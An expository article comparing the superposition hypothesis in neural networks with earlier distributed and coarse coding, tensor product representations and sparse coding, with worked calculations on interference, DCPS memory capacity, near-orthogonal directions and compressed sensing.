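# The superposition hypothesis compared with tensor product representations, distributed coding and sparse coding

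## How a vector can carry several meanings at once

The superposition hypothesis is that an artificial neural network can record more properties of its input than it has numbers to record them in, as long as only a few of those properties are present at any one time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a group based largely at the AI company Anthropic, gave the hypothesis its standard form. Distributed codes and tensor product representations, both from the 1980s, and sparse coding, from the 1990s, address related problems. All four describe a vector, or list of numbers, that carries several meanings at once, and one short equation fits them all more or less well.

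### Units, vectors and directions

A neural network consists of simple computing units, also called neurons. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and the activations of a group of units, such as a layer, form a vector. Three units with activations 0.2, 0 and 1.5 give the vector (0.2, 0, 1.5), which is a point in three-dimensional space or, equally, an arrow from the origin to that point. The space has as many dimensions as the group has units. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) defines the states of a network as such vectors, and *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) calls the space they lie in the network's representation space.

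A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "red" or "is a French word". In the simplest arrangement, each feature has its own unit. The feature's direction, the vector that stands for it, is then one of the axes of the space, with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. A direction can also combine several units. In a layer of two units, for example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) involves both, and a larger multiple of that vector represents more of the feature.

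The dot product recovers a feature's value from a vector. It multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. If one of them is a direction of length 1, the result measures how far the other extends along that direction. Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero, and then a feature stored along one does not affect the reading of the other. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are orthogonal because 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Features stored along these directions each use both units, but each can still be read without error.

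Linear independence is a weaker condition, requiring only that no vector in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are linearly independent, but their dot product is 0.6, so when the second feature alone is active at strength 1, the first appears to be active at 0.6. This false signal is called interference, or "crosstalk" in older papers. In this case, algebra can remove it. Dividing the layer's second number by 0.8 gives the strength of the second feature, and subtracting 0.6 times that strength from the first number gives the strength of the first feature.

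Now add a third feature with the direction (0, 1). The vector (0.6, 0.8) might mean the second feature at full strength, or it might mean the first at 0.6 together with the third at 0.8. Algebra alone can't determine which, because three vectors in two dimensions are never linearly independent. Smolensky concluded more generally that n independent patterns need at least n units, and he called this restriction demanding. Knowledge about the features might still resolve the ambiguity. If they are sparse, meaning that only a few of the many possible features are active on any one input, then one active feature is a better guess than two. The superposition hypothesis depends on such guesses being right nearly all the time.

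A transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, has such vectors in two main places. The first is the residual stream, a running vector that the network keeps for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. In every layer, attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each vector by itself. Both add their output to the stream. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus the sum of all the outputs added so far, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. The second place is inside each MLP, which has its own, usually much wider, vector. A nonlinear function acts on each unit of this vector separately. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

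The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing, because one could rotate every vector in it, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and leave the network's behavior unchanged. The nonlinear function inside an MLP breaks this symmetry. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that features are somewhat more likely to line up with its axes, which correspond to single units.

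### One equation and the hypothesis behind it

Suppose there are n features and m dimensions. Write dᵢ for the direction of feature i, and xᵢ for the strength with which that feature is active. Then the activation vector is

h = Σ xᵢdᵢ = Dx.

The matrix D, called the dictionary, has m rows and n columns, one column for each feature direction. It is overcomplete when n is larger than m. The vector x has n entries, most of them zero if the features are sparse. If the columns are the three directions above, in the order (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1), and the strengths are x = (2, 1, 0), the sum is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

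This is only a mathematical definition. The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that a trained network's activations really have this form. Elhage and colleagues split it into two properties. Decomposability means that the activations break down into features that one can understand independently, and linearity means that each feature corresponds to a direction. Only the step from x to h is linear; the features themselves may be very complicated functions of the input (no simple formula turns pixels into "dog snout"). The main argument for the hypothesis is that a layer first computes weighted sums of its inputs, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, while a feature stored in some other way would take several.

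Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, all but 16 of them from the last two years. Their paper, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that a large share of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify their methods. It also repeats a distinction between a strong version, that all features are directions, and a weak one, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version is hard to refute, because a failure with one feature or model is not evidence against the others.

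Whether a network appears to represent information linearly also depends on which features researchers look for. Lee and colleagues describe research on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. The network, which played both sides, stored the board linearly in terms of "my" pieces and "yours", which simple linear readouts told apart with 99% accuracy. The researchers had first trained readouts to tell black pieces from white, and the accuracy of only 62 to 75% looked like evidence against linearity.

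*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. This uncertainty also affects the superposition hypothesis, because comparing the number of directions with the number of dimensions makes sense only for features that are directions.

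### Four proposals, four questions

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) studied distributed codes, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in representing many items. The more obvious scheme, a local code, uses one unit for each item. They studied distributed codes because they are more efficient, since a unit that responds to only one rare item is inactive most of the time.

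Smolensky asked how a vector can hold structure. If the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" are simply added, the total is the same whichever animal does the chasing, because the order of addition makes no difference. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that neural networks were unfit to represent structured thought, and Smolensky describes the work as a response to them. A tensor product representation (TPR) separates fillers, such as "cats", from roles, such as "subject", and joins each filler to its role by a kind of multiplication before adding the results. *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, a 1987 conference paper by Smolensky, had already set out the scheme in brief.

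Sparse coding began as an attempt to explain why simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals, each respond to structure of a particular orientation and scale in one small part of the visual field. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that a program trained to describe photographs of natural scenes accurately, with as few active components as possible, learns components that closely resemble the patterns these cells respond to. Their dictionary had 192 components for patches of 256 pixels, but the method also allowed overcomplete dictionaries, which have more components than pixels. Olshausen and Field (1997) gave particular attention to the overcomplete case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*.

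The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for why many artificial neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues observe that in an ideal image classifier, each neuron would respond to one property, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Some real neurons do, but many don't, and in language models such neurons seem to be rare. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, we should expect polysemantic neurons, because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

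The same equation describes all four, with different things in its places.

| Proposal | h | x | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed codes | activity of a group of units | which items are present | for each item, the pattern that stands for it |
| Tensor product representations | activity of a group of "binding" units | which filler occupies which role | for each filler in a role, a pattern computed from a filler vector and a role vector |
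| Sparse coding | an image patch, pixel by pixel | strengths of the components, as a model of neurons' activity | the components, learned from images |
| Superposition | activations of a layer | strengths of the features | the feature directions, acquired in training |

The equation fits distributed codes least closely. Hinton and colleagues mostly assumed units that are either on or off, so a unit shared by two active items is just on, but the equation gives it a value of 2. They mention units with whole-number activity levels as a variation, and the equation holds exactly for those.

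In sparse coding, the neurons are the entries of x and describe an external image h, whereas in the superposition hypothesis, the neurons are the entries of h and x is a list of features that nobody observes directly. Elhage and colleagues note this reversal. Because of it, a result about sparse activity in the visual cortex does not carry over to the units of a language model, even where the algebra is identical.

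### Two meanings of "superposition"

The word "superposition" is older than the hypothesis and used to mean something else. In Smolensky's papers, it means vector addition, so the representation of several propositions together is the sum of their separate representations. Olshausen and Field use the word in the same way when they call an image a "linear superposition" of basis functions. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses it to mean that a layer has more features than dimensions. Formally, a layer is in superposition if the matrix DᵀD, which lists the dot product of every feature direction with every other, has no inverse, as is always the case when there are more features than dimensions.

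The older meaning of "superposition" concerns how parts combine, and the newer one concerns how many parts there are. Ten features on ten orthogonal directions add up to an activation vector without any superposition in the newer sense. The newer meaning presupposes the older, because a linear representation adds its features together. The earliest use of the term for artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues know of falls between the two meanings. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues suggested that the vector for a word with several senses is a superposition of one vector for each sense, and then extended the idea to a large stock of sparse components. "Summation" is a plainer name for the older idea and leaves "superposition" free for the newer one.

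"Distributed" is similarly ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example with sixteen items, four shapes in four colours. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each item. A distributed code could use four neurons for shape and four for colour, which separates the independent properties. It could also give each item a different on-off pattern over just four neurons, which represents more items than there are neurons. Only the second distributed code resembles superposition. Counting the neurons that take part in each feature doesn't identify superposition either. In the earlier pair (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), both neurons take part in both features, but there is no superposition.

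### Five claims in one hypothesis

The term "superposition hypothesis" covers several claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

(a) **Items can share units.** A network can represent many things as patterns over the same units, without keeping a unit for each.

(b) **More directions than dimensions are usable if few are active at once.** This claim is about geometry and recovering x from h, so it could be true even if no network had ever worked this way.

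(c) **Training produces such codes when features are sparse.** Training might fail to find a good way of packing features even if one exists. Elhage and colleagues tested this on very small networks, using artificial data whose features they knew.

(d) **Large language models contain such codes.** Nobody has a list of the true features to check this claim against, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

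(e) **Networks compute on packed features without unpacking them.** Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute values of features stored in superposition, and conjectured that real networks are "noisily simulating" much larger and sparser ones.

None of the five claims is about which features belong to the same object. An image of a red triangle beside a blue square activates the features "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square", and so does an image of a blue triangle beside a red square. Elhage and colleagues say that their work does not address this binding question. A network could satisfy all five claims and still confuse the two images, unless it also had features for particular combinations, such as "red triangle", or some way of linking a colour to a shape.

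## Distributed and coarse coding in the 1980s

The idea that many items can share the same units is the oldest part of the superposition hypothesis. Researchers working on distributed codes in the 1980s wanted items to share units so that knowledge about one item would carry over to similar ones, and so that a network would need fewer units. The superposition hypothesis is mostly about reducing the number of units, and calculations from the 1980s already showed that this reduction depends on sparsity.

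### What a network gains when items share units

Hinton and colleagues imagine a network that represents each kind of animal as a pattern over one group of units, with overlapping patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee" change. Many of these units are also active for "gorilla", so the network now associates gorillas with liking onions too, though somewhat less strongly. In a local code, only chimpanzees activate the unit whose connections change, so some extra process has to carry the knowledge over to gorillas.

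Later learning can narrow the generalisation. Suppose that the pattern for each ape has one part that all apes share and another that differs between species. Learning that chimpanzees like onions changes the connections from both parts. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, this undoes the change to the connections from the shared part, and the liking for onions stays linked to the part specific to chimpanzees.

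The same overlap also causes interference. Hinton and colleagues point out that orthogonal patterns would prevent interference but also generalisation. Overlap harms a network that has to memorise unrelated facts, but helps one that has to infer new facts, such as what gorillas eat. In the superposition hypothesis, by contrast, overlap is mainly a drawback of fitting in more features.

Sharing also makes it easier to add new concepts. In a local code, a new concept needs a spare unit that already has suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that any unit connects to all six units in a particular set is one in a million. A distributed code can instead create a new pattern through small changes to many existing connections.

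The hardest case for a distributed code is one in which similar items need unrelated treatment, such as mapping spelling to meaning, since words with similar spellings rarely have similar meanings. Hinton and colleagues analysed a three-layer network for this task. The bottom layer represents the letters of a word, and the top layer represents its meaning as a set of small semantic features. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a set of words and supports every semantic feature that occurs in the meaning of any of them. A semantic feature turns on only if all the active middle units support it. The correct features always turn on, and a wrong one turns on only if every active unit's set happens to contain a word with that feature.

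Let p be the proportion of words whose meaning includes a given semantic feature, w the number of words in each unit's set, and u the number of middle units that each word activates. For a wrong feature, the chance that none of the other w − 1 words in a set has it is (1 − p)^(w−1). The chance that all u units wrongly support it is therefore

f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u.

With p = 0.01, w = 200 and u = 100, f is about 0.0000005. The ratio of words to middle units is w/u, so this layer represents twice as many words as it has units, almost without error. If the sets grow to 400 words, the ratio rises to four and f to 0.16. If w stays at 200 but the meanings become denser, with p = 0.1, f is almost 1 and nearly every semantic feature turns on for every word.

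By 1986 there was a calculation in which items outnumber units, a simple threshold reads out the items, and the readout's success depends on sparsity. It is a special case because the layer represents only one word at a time, whereas the superposition hypothesis requires several features to be active together and still readable.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network of this kind, with 20 middle units for 20 words, so the experiment tested whether words can share units but not whether they can outnumber them. After long training, the network produced the correct meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit slightly raised the error rate for several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of these it produced exactly the meaning of another word. The researchers compare this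 to a reading disorder in which people with brain damage see PEACH and say "apricot".

In another test, they added noise to the connections, which reduced accuracy to 64.3%, and then retrained the network on most of the words. Its performance on the omitted words also improved, even though spellings and meanings were paired at random. Every connection helps to store every word, so retraining on some words removes noise that affects the others. A network with a separate unit for each word would not recover this way, so the result is good evidence that the words shared units.

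### Why broad units can be more accurate than narrow ones

Hinton and colleagues worked out the saving in units for a simpler problem, recording a dot's position on a plane with units that are either on or off. They defined accuracy as the number of different codes that appear as the dot moves a standard distance.

One scheme assigns some units to intervals of the horizontal coordinate and others to intervals of the vertical coordinate. Its accuracy is proportional to the number of units, but it fails with two dots because dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) activate the same four units as dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). This is the same binding problem as with the red triangle and the blue square.

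A local code avoids the problem by dividing the plane into small cells and giving each cell a unit. But 100 units form only a 10 by 10 grid, so a dot that crosses the whole plane produces only ten different codes. In general, accuracy on a plane is proportional to the square root of the number of units, and in k dimensions it is proportional to the kth root.

A coarse code for the position of a dot gives each unit a large circular zone, or receptive field, that overlaps many others. The unit is on whenever the dot is in its zone. A single active unit locates the dot only roughly, but the dot must lie where the zones of all the active units overlap, and that region can be very small.

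To calculate the accuracy, suppose that n zones of radius r have their centres scattered evenly at random over a plane of area A, and that the dot moves along a line of length L. The code changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone. If we ignore the ends of the line, the dot crosses each zone whose centre lies within a strip of length L and width 2r around the line. This strip contains about 2rLn/A centres. The dot enters and leaves each of these zones once, so the code changes about 4rLn/A times. Accuracy is therefore proportional to nr.

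For 100 zones of radius 0.1 on a square with sides of length 1, this gives about 40 changes along a line from one side to the other. Doubling the radius gives about 80. The local code, also with 100 units, produced ten different codes along such a line.

In three dimensions, the strip becomes a cylinder around the line, and its cross-section is a disc whose area grows with r². In k dimensions, the cross-section has k − 1 dimensions and its volume grows with r to the power k − 1. The number of zones on the line is still proportional to n, so

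accuracy ∝ n r^(k−1).

Six numbers describe the orientation and position of an edge in three-dimensional space and the point where it stops. For such a feature, doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. Hinton and colleagues suggest that this might be why some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a complex feature anywhere in a fairly large area. These large fields might serve to locate the feature precisely, although researchers often took them as a step towards recognising it regardless of where it is.

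The formula counts distinct codes, however small the difference between them. Neighbouring codes typically differ in just one unit, so reaching the full accuracy requires units that respond reliably.

The same principle applies to items that have no position in space. Each unit responds to a set of items, and the active units together identify the item that belongs to all their sets. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) similarly describes features in modern networks as overlapping sets of neurons. According to the paper, this overlap can explain superposition just as nearly orthogonal directions can.

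### The limit on crowding

Hinton and colleagues wrote that coarse coding works only if the features present are "relatively sparse". If many dots lie close together, each zone contains several of them, and many different arrangements of dots activate the same units. Units that count the dots in their zones help only a little. As a rule of thumb, the diameter of the zones should be about the same as the distance between dots that are present at the same time. A designer therefore has to choose between locating isolated dots accurately and telling neighbouring dots apart.

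Local codes are wasteful when features are rare, because a unit that is on half the time carries one bit of information and a unit that is rarely on carries much less. Coarse coding makes each unit active more often, so each unit carries more information. If the features are so common that the units of a local code would already be on about half the time, coarse coding can only make the code worse.

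This is close to the sparsity condition in the superposition hypothesis. Bau notes that Hinton had already written about the sparse features that Elhage and colleagues used in their toy models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the later condition in one line:

active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ patterns of active features,

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". This condition only counts features, whereas the 1986 condition is about distance. Ten dots spread over the plane may cause no trouble when ten dots in one corner do. In a coarse code, interference falls mainly on the neighbours of whatever is present, because similar items have similar patterns. A code in which the overlaps are unrelated to meaning spreads interference more evenly, and there the number of active features matters more than which ones they are.

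Coarse coding has another limitation, which a count of features does not capture. If other parts of the network respond to the sum of the active units' effects, similar patterns must have similar effects, so coarse coding is useful only where the right response to an item is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues thought this nearly always holds for positions in space if the scale is fine enough. In other domains, a coarse code needs sets of items that have something useful in common.

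### A memory for 15,625 facts in 2,000 units

*A Distributed Connectionist Production System* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1988) describes DCPS, a complete program that uses coarse coding. A production system applies if-then rules to a list of facts in a working memory. In DCPS, each fact is a triple of symbols, such as (F A B), from an alphabet of 25. There are 25³, or 15,625, possible triples, and the memory typically holds about six at a time. A local code would need one unit for each possible triple, but DCPS has only 2,000 units.

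Each DCPS unit has a table with three columns of six randomly chosen symbols. It responds to any triple whose symbols each appear in the corresponding column, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 of the 15,625 possible triples. On average, about 28 of the 2,000 units respond to a given triple (2,000 × 216/15,625 = 27.6). DCPS stores a triple by turning on all of these units. An outside observer can check whether a triple is present by looking at the percentage of its units that are on.

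DCPS represents 15,625 triples as directions in a 2,000-dimensional space. The units' tables determine how much these directions overlap. If a unit's third column contains B, the column has five more places for the other 24 symbols. A unit that responds to (F A B) therefore also responds to (F A C) with probability 5/24, and the two triples share about six of their 28 units. Scaled to length 1, their patterns have a dot product of about 0.21. For two triples that differ in all three symbols, the probability falls to (5/24)³ and the dot product to about 0.009. Most pairs of patterns are therefore nearly orthogonal, and only similar triples overlap substantially.

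When Touretzky and Hinton stored (F A B) and (F C D), 55 units came on, one of which belonged to both triples. The strongest absent triple had 42% of its units on, and the average over all possible triples was 2.7%. They then stored more triples and measured what share of the strongest absent triple's units were on. If a triple counted as present with 75% of its units on, the first errors appeared when an absent triple reached that level.

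| Triples stored | Very similar, such as (F A A), (F A B) | Chosen at random | No symbols in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 38% |
| 4 | 74% | 48% | 45% |
| 5 | 86% | 49% | 47% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 55% |
| 20 | – | 74% | 66% |
| 25 | – | 78% | 70% |

The memory could hold about 20 random triples before the strongest absent triple reached 75%. It could hold only four very similar triples, and after ten, the strongest absent triple was indistinguishable from those present. With triples that had no symbols in common, even 25 caused no errors. The memory therefore has no fixed capacity. Errors also stay local, so a memory full of triples that begin with F and A may give the wrong answer about (F A P) but still give the right one about (G S Q). These measurements support both conditions on sparsity, which are that only a few triples can be present at once and that the limit is lower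 when they resemble one another.

DCPS also satisfies the newer condition. It has far fewer active triples (six) than units (2,000), fewer units than possible triples (15,625), and far fewer possible triples than possible sets of six (roughly 2 × 10²²). So DCPS is a working example of claim (b), that more directions than dimensions are usable if few are active at once. However, Touretzky and Hinton designed the code using random tables, so DCPS provides no evidence that training would find such a code.

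The units of DCPS are either on or off, so storing triples isn't quite summation and deletion is imperfect. Deleting a triple turns off all its units, including any it shares with triples that should stay. After 24 random deletions, a stored triple kept on average 76% of its units. After 15 deletions of very similar triples, a stored triple had none left. If the units held whole numbers and the patterns were added, subtracting a stored pattern would remove it and leave the others intact.

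Touretzky and Hinton also wanted to know whether a network could use such a memory. Earlier analyses had shown that coarse coding was efficient, but the patterns might become more and more blurred if several coarse-coded groups of units repeatedly influenced one another. In DCPS, a typical rule requires two triples to be in memory and then adds or deletes others. Two more groups, of 2,000 units each, find the two triples. Each group receives the memory's whole pattern, but its units inhibit one another so that only about 28 can stay on, enough for one triple. Units that represent the rules support the triples their rules require. Through this competition, each group usually settles on one triple from the mixture. The network never computes the percentages that an outside observer would use.

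### Four codes for coloured shapes

The word network and DCPS both let many items share units, but the word layer represents one word at a time, whereas DCPS stores several triples together. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe gave four example codes for coloured shapes, ranging from the most local to the most distributed. Chris Olah (2023) argued in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* that these codes do not form a single scale.

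The table adds a semi-distributed code to the three codes for sixteen coloured shapes described earlier. The last column lists what a later neuron can pick out if it adds up its inputs with suitable weights and fires when the total exceeds a threshold.

| Thorpe's name | Neurons | How the code works | What one later neuron can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | one neuron for each coloured shape | any set of coloured shapes |
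| Semi-local | 8 | one neuron for each colour and one for each shape | any colour, any shape or any one coloured shape, but not every set |
| Semi-distributed | fewer than 8 | colours are overlapping patterns on one group of neurons, shapes on another | any one colour or shape, but not every set |
| High-distributed | 4 | a different on-off pattern for each coloured shape | any one coloured shape, but not most colours or shapes |

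The local code is wasteful but flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square together without confusion. With positive weights on only the black-circle and white-triangle neurons, a later neuron can also fire for those two combinations but not for black triangles or white circles.

The semi-local code cannot support that choice. Let b, w, c and t be the weights that the later neuron gives to black, white, circle and triangle. It should fire for black circles and white triangles, so b + c and w + t must both exceed the threshold. It should stay silent for black triangles and white circles, so b + t and w + c must not. But each pair of sums has the same total, b + c + w + t, so the first two sums cannot both exceed the threshold if neither of the last two does.

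Hinton and colleagues ran into the same problem in a tiny language in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. No set of weights on single letters separates the words from the non-words. They solved this by adding units for the pairs "wi" and "le", which makes the code more local.

In the high-distributed code, a later neuron can recognise any one item by giving positive weights to the neurons that should be on and negative weights to the others. But the four patterns for red things need not have anything in common, so usually no weighted sum picks out "red". The code also cannot represent two objects at once, because turning on both patterns may produce the pattern for a third. It has no natural way to represent something between two items, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

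The semi-distributed code most resembles superposition as Elhage and colleagues describe it. In one of Olah's examples, neurons A and B together represent "green", while D and E together represent "square". Neuron A is polysemantic because it also responds to other colours, but the direction A + B represents a single feature.

In the local code, a weighted sum can detect "red" by adding up the four neurons for red shapes. Olah nevertheless thinks it is wrong to say that the code has a feature for red, since each neuron stands for a particular coloured shape. Detecting a property in a trained network therefore shows that the information is present, but not which features the network itself uses.

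### Composition and superposition

Olah distinguishes two strategies for distributed coding. In composition, a network represents an object by activating several independent features, such as "green" and "square". In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns. The semi-local code uses only composition, the high-distributed code uses only superposition, the semi-distributed code uses both, and the local code uses neither.

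The strategies compete for the same limited supply of patterns. A group of m neurons that are either on or off has 2^m possible patterns, and Olah describes a "volume" that grows as exp(m). If n features can combine freely, they have 2^n combinations. Each combination needs its own pattern, so n can be at most m. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so there is room for 2^m of them. Ten neurons can therefore represent up to ten features that combine freely or 1,024 that never occur together.

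Sparse features lie in between. Suppose there are 100 features and at most two are ever present together. That gives 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 combinations, which fit into the 8,192 patterns of 13 neurons. Olah calls the combinations that never or rarely occur "holes", which a network can use to store other features. More generally, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), specifying which k of d features are active takes about k log₂(d/k) bits when k is much smaller than d.

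The counting argument shows only that enough patterns exist, not that later neurons could read them easily. By the same count, DCPS could specify its six triples with about 75 bits, yet it uses 2,000 units. The extra units make it possible to check whether a triple is present simply by counting how many units are on. The argument applies to units with continuous activations only if their precision is limited, because, as Hinton and colleagues remark, a single activation of unlimited precision could hold any amount of information.

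The limit on crowding in coarse codes is an example of the same competition. A few broad units can cover many positions only if most combinations of dots do not occur, which conflicts with letting any number of dots appear anywhere. The more often dots crowd together, the fewer positions the units can cover.

Olah's distinction also separates two benefits that people often attribute jointly to distributed codes. Generalisation to new cases comes from composition, as when the pattern for a chimpanzee includes a part that stands for apes in general. The ability to represent more features than there are neurons comes from superposition, as in the calculation about words. In Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, the argument against local codes begins with the question of whether there is a neuron for the combination "big, yellow Volkswagen". This argument is a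 case for composition, and it would hold even if every feature had its own neuron.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in a large language model, calls superposition "a subtype of distributed representation". That agrees with Olah's division and with the older work. Claim (a), that items can share units, was therefore not new in 2022. Olah did not present the division as new either, and asked readers of the informal note for references to earlier work that draws the same distinction.

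### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Real neurons can also respond to combinations. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) reported that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task, which they call mixed selectivity. As the review *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains, they analysed recordings from monkeys doing a memory task and found that the important factor is whether the mixture is nonlinear. A neuron that responds specially to a combination of colour and shape adds a dimension to the code, whereas one that only sums its responses to each does not. The number of distinctions that a weighted sum can draw grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so these neurons help the brain in the same way that the units for "wi" and "le" helped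 in the tiny language. Superposition instead represents more features than there are dimensions. It too typically produces neurons with mixed selectivity, as Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, but Shi and colleagues stress that establishing superposition also requires testing whether the feature directions overlap and whether the features can still be read. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only a limited amount of nonlinear mixing in the two areas it compares, with more in the prefrontal one.

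## Fitting more directions than dimensions

DCPS is one working example of claim (b), that more directions than dimensions are usable if few are active at once. How far the claim holds for vector codes in general depends on geometry. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions.

### Three directions in a plane

Three features can be represented in a plane by three arrows of length 1, drawn from the same point at 120° to one another. The dot product of any two arrows is −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is the first arrow, and the readings, which are its dot products with the three arrows, are 1, −½ and −½. The interference is large but negative, so applying a ReLU to each reading removes it and leaves the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. Elhage and colleagues note that, with a ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only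 one feature is active.

If two features are active, each of them reads 1 − ½ = ½, and the inactive one reads −½ − ½ = −1. After the ReLU, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, so the right features appear, but at half strength. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero, the same as when no feature is active.

The readout causes the halved strengths, and the correct ones can still be recovered from the vector. Subtracting the lowest reading from all three and multiplying the results by ⅔ turns the readings ½, ½, −1 into 1, 1, 0, and the readings 1, −½, −½ into 1, 0, 0. This rule recovers the strengths exactly if none is negative and at least one feature is inactive, but no rule can distinguish three equally active features from three inactive ones. The rule works because it compares the readings with one another, whereas a ReLU treats each reading separately.

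In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can be chosen so that no two have a positive dot product, for instance both directions along every axis. With more directions, some interference is positive, and a plain ReLU lets it through. Subtracting a fixed amount from each reading before the ReLU also removes positive interference if it is small, as it usually is in a space with thousands of dimensions.

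### Random directions in high dimensions

A coin toss for each coordinate can set the sign of a direction in m dimensions. Each coordinate is then +1/√m or −1/√m, which gives the vector length 1. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of m terms, each +1/m or −1/m with equal probability. Most of the terms cancel, leaving a sum with a typical size (standard deviation) of 1/√m. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists a width of 4,096 for several well-known language models, including Mistral 7B. At that width, the typical size of the dot product is 1/64, or about 0.016.

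Much larger values are extremely rare. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard bound: the chance that the dot product of two random directions lies outside ±μ is at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). Since n directions form about n²/2 pairs, some set of n directions has no pair outside ±μ as long as

n < exp(mμ²/4).

For m = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, which allows angles between about 84° and 96°, this guarantees room for 28,000 directions. Exact orthogonality would allow only 4,096. For μ = 0.2, the guarantee rises to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

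So there is no shortage of directions, and the limit comes from the number of features that are active together. If k features are active at strength 1, the reading of an inactive feature is a sum of k small dot products with random signs. Its typical size is √k × 1/√m, so

typical interference ≈ √(k/m).

Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions has a million features, and a feature counts as present if its reading exceeds ½. Treating the interference as normally distributed gives the following estimates.

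| Active features | Typical interference | Inactive features wrongly counted as present |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 156,000 |

With 50 active features, the threshold is 4.5 standard deviations from zero, and errors are rare. With 1,000, it is only one standard deviation from zero, so false features outnumber true ones by more than a hundred to one, and about 16% of the true ones fall below the threshold. The total number of features affects the number of chances for an error but not the size of the interference.

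Luisto measured the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) between the vectors that GPT-2 assigns to tokens at its input. The average is 0.27, whereas random vectors in the same 768 dimensions would typically be within about 0.04 of zero. Randomness is therefore a poor description of the vectors researchers can observe directly. This doesn't refute near-orthogonality, because that is a claim about features, not tokens. If a token's vector is a sum of several feature directions, two tokens that share some features should have similar vectors even if all the feature directions are nearly orthogonal.

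### Compressed sensing

The threshold in the table uses one reading at a time. A readout that considers the whole vector might do much better, as in the plane. The mathematical field of compressed sensing, which David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and others developed in the mid-2000s, studies how much better. In *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (2004), Candes and Tao showed that a small number of random measurements is enough to reconstruct a sparse signal very accurately. Here, the signal is the list x of n feature strengths, and the measurements are the m entries of h = Dx. If at most k features are active, a number of dimensions of order

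k log(n/k)

is enough to recover x exactly.

This expression comes from the conditions D must meet for recovery to work. Recovery fails if D maps two different inputs to the same vector, which happens when D maps their difference to zero. If each input has at most k active features, the difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, so D must not map any non-zero vector this sparse to zero. To tolerate a little noise, D should also roughly preserve the lengths of these vectors, a condition called the restricted isometry property.

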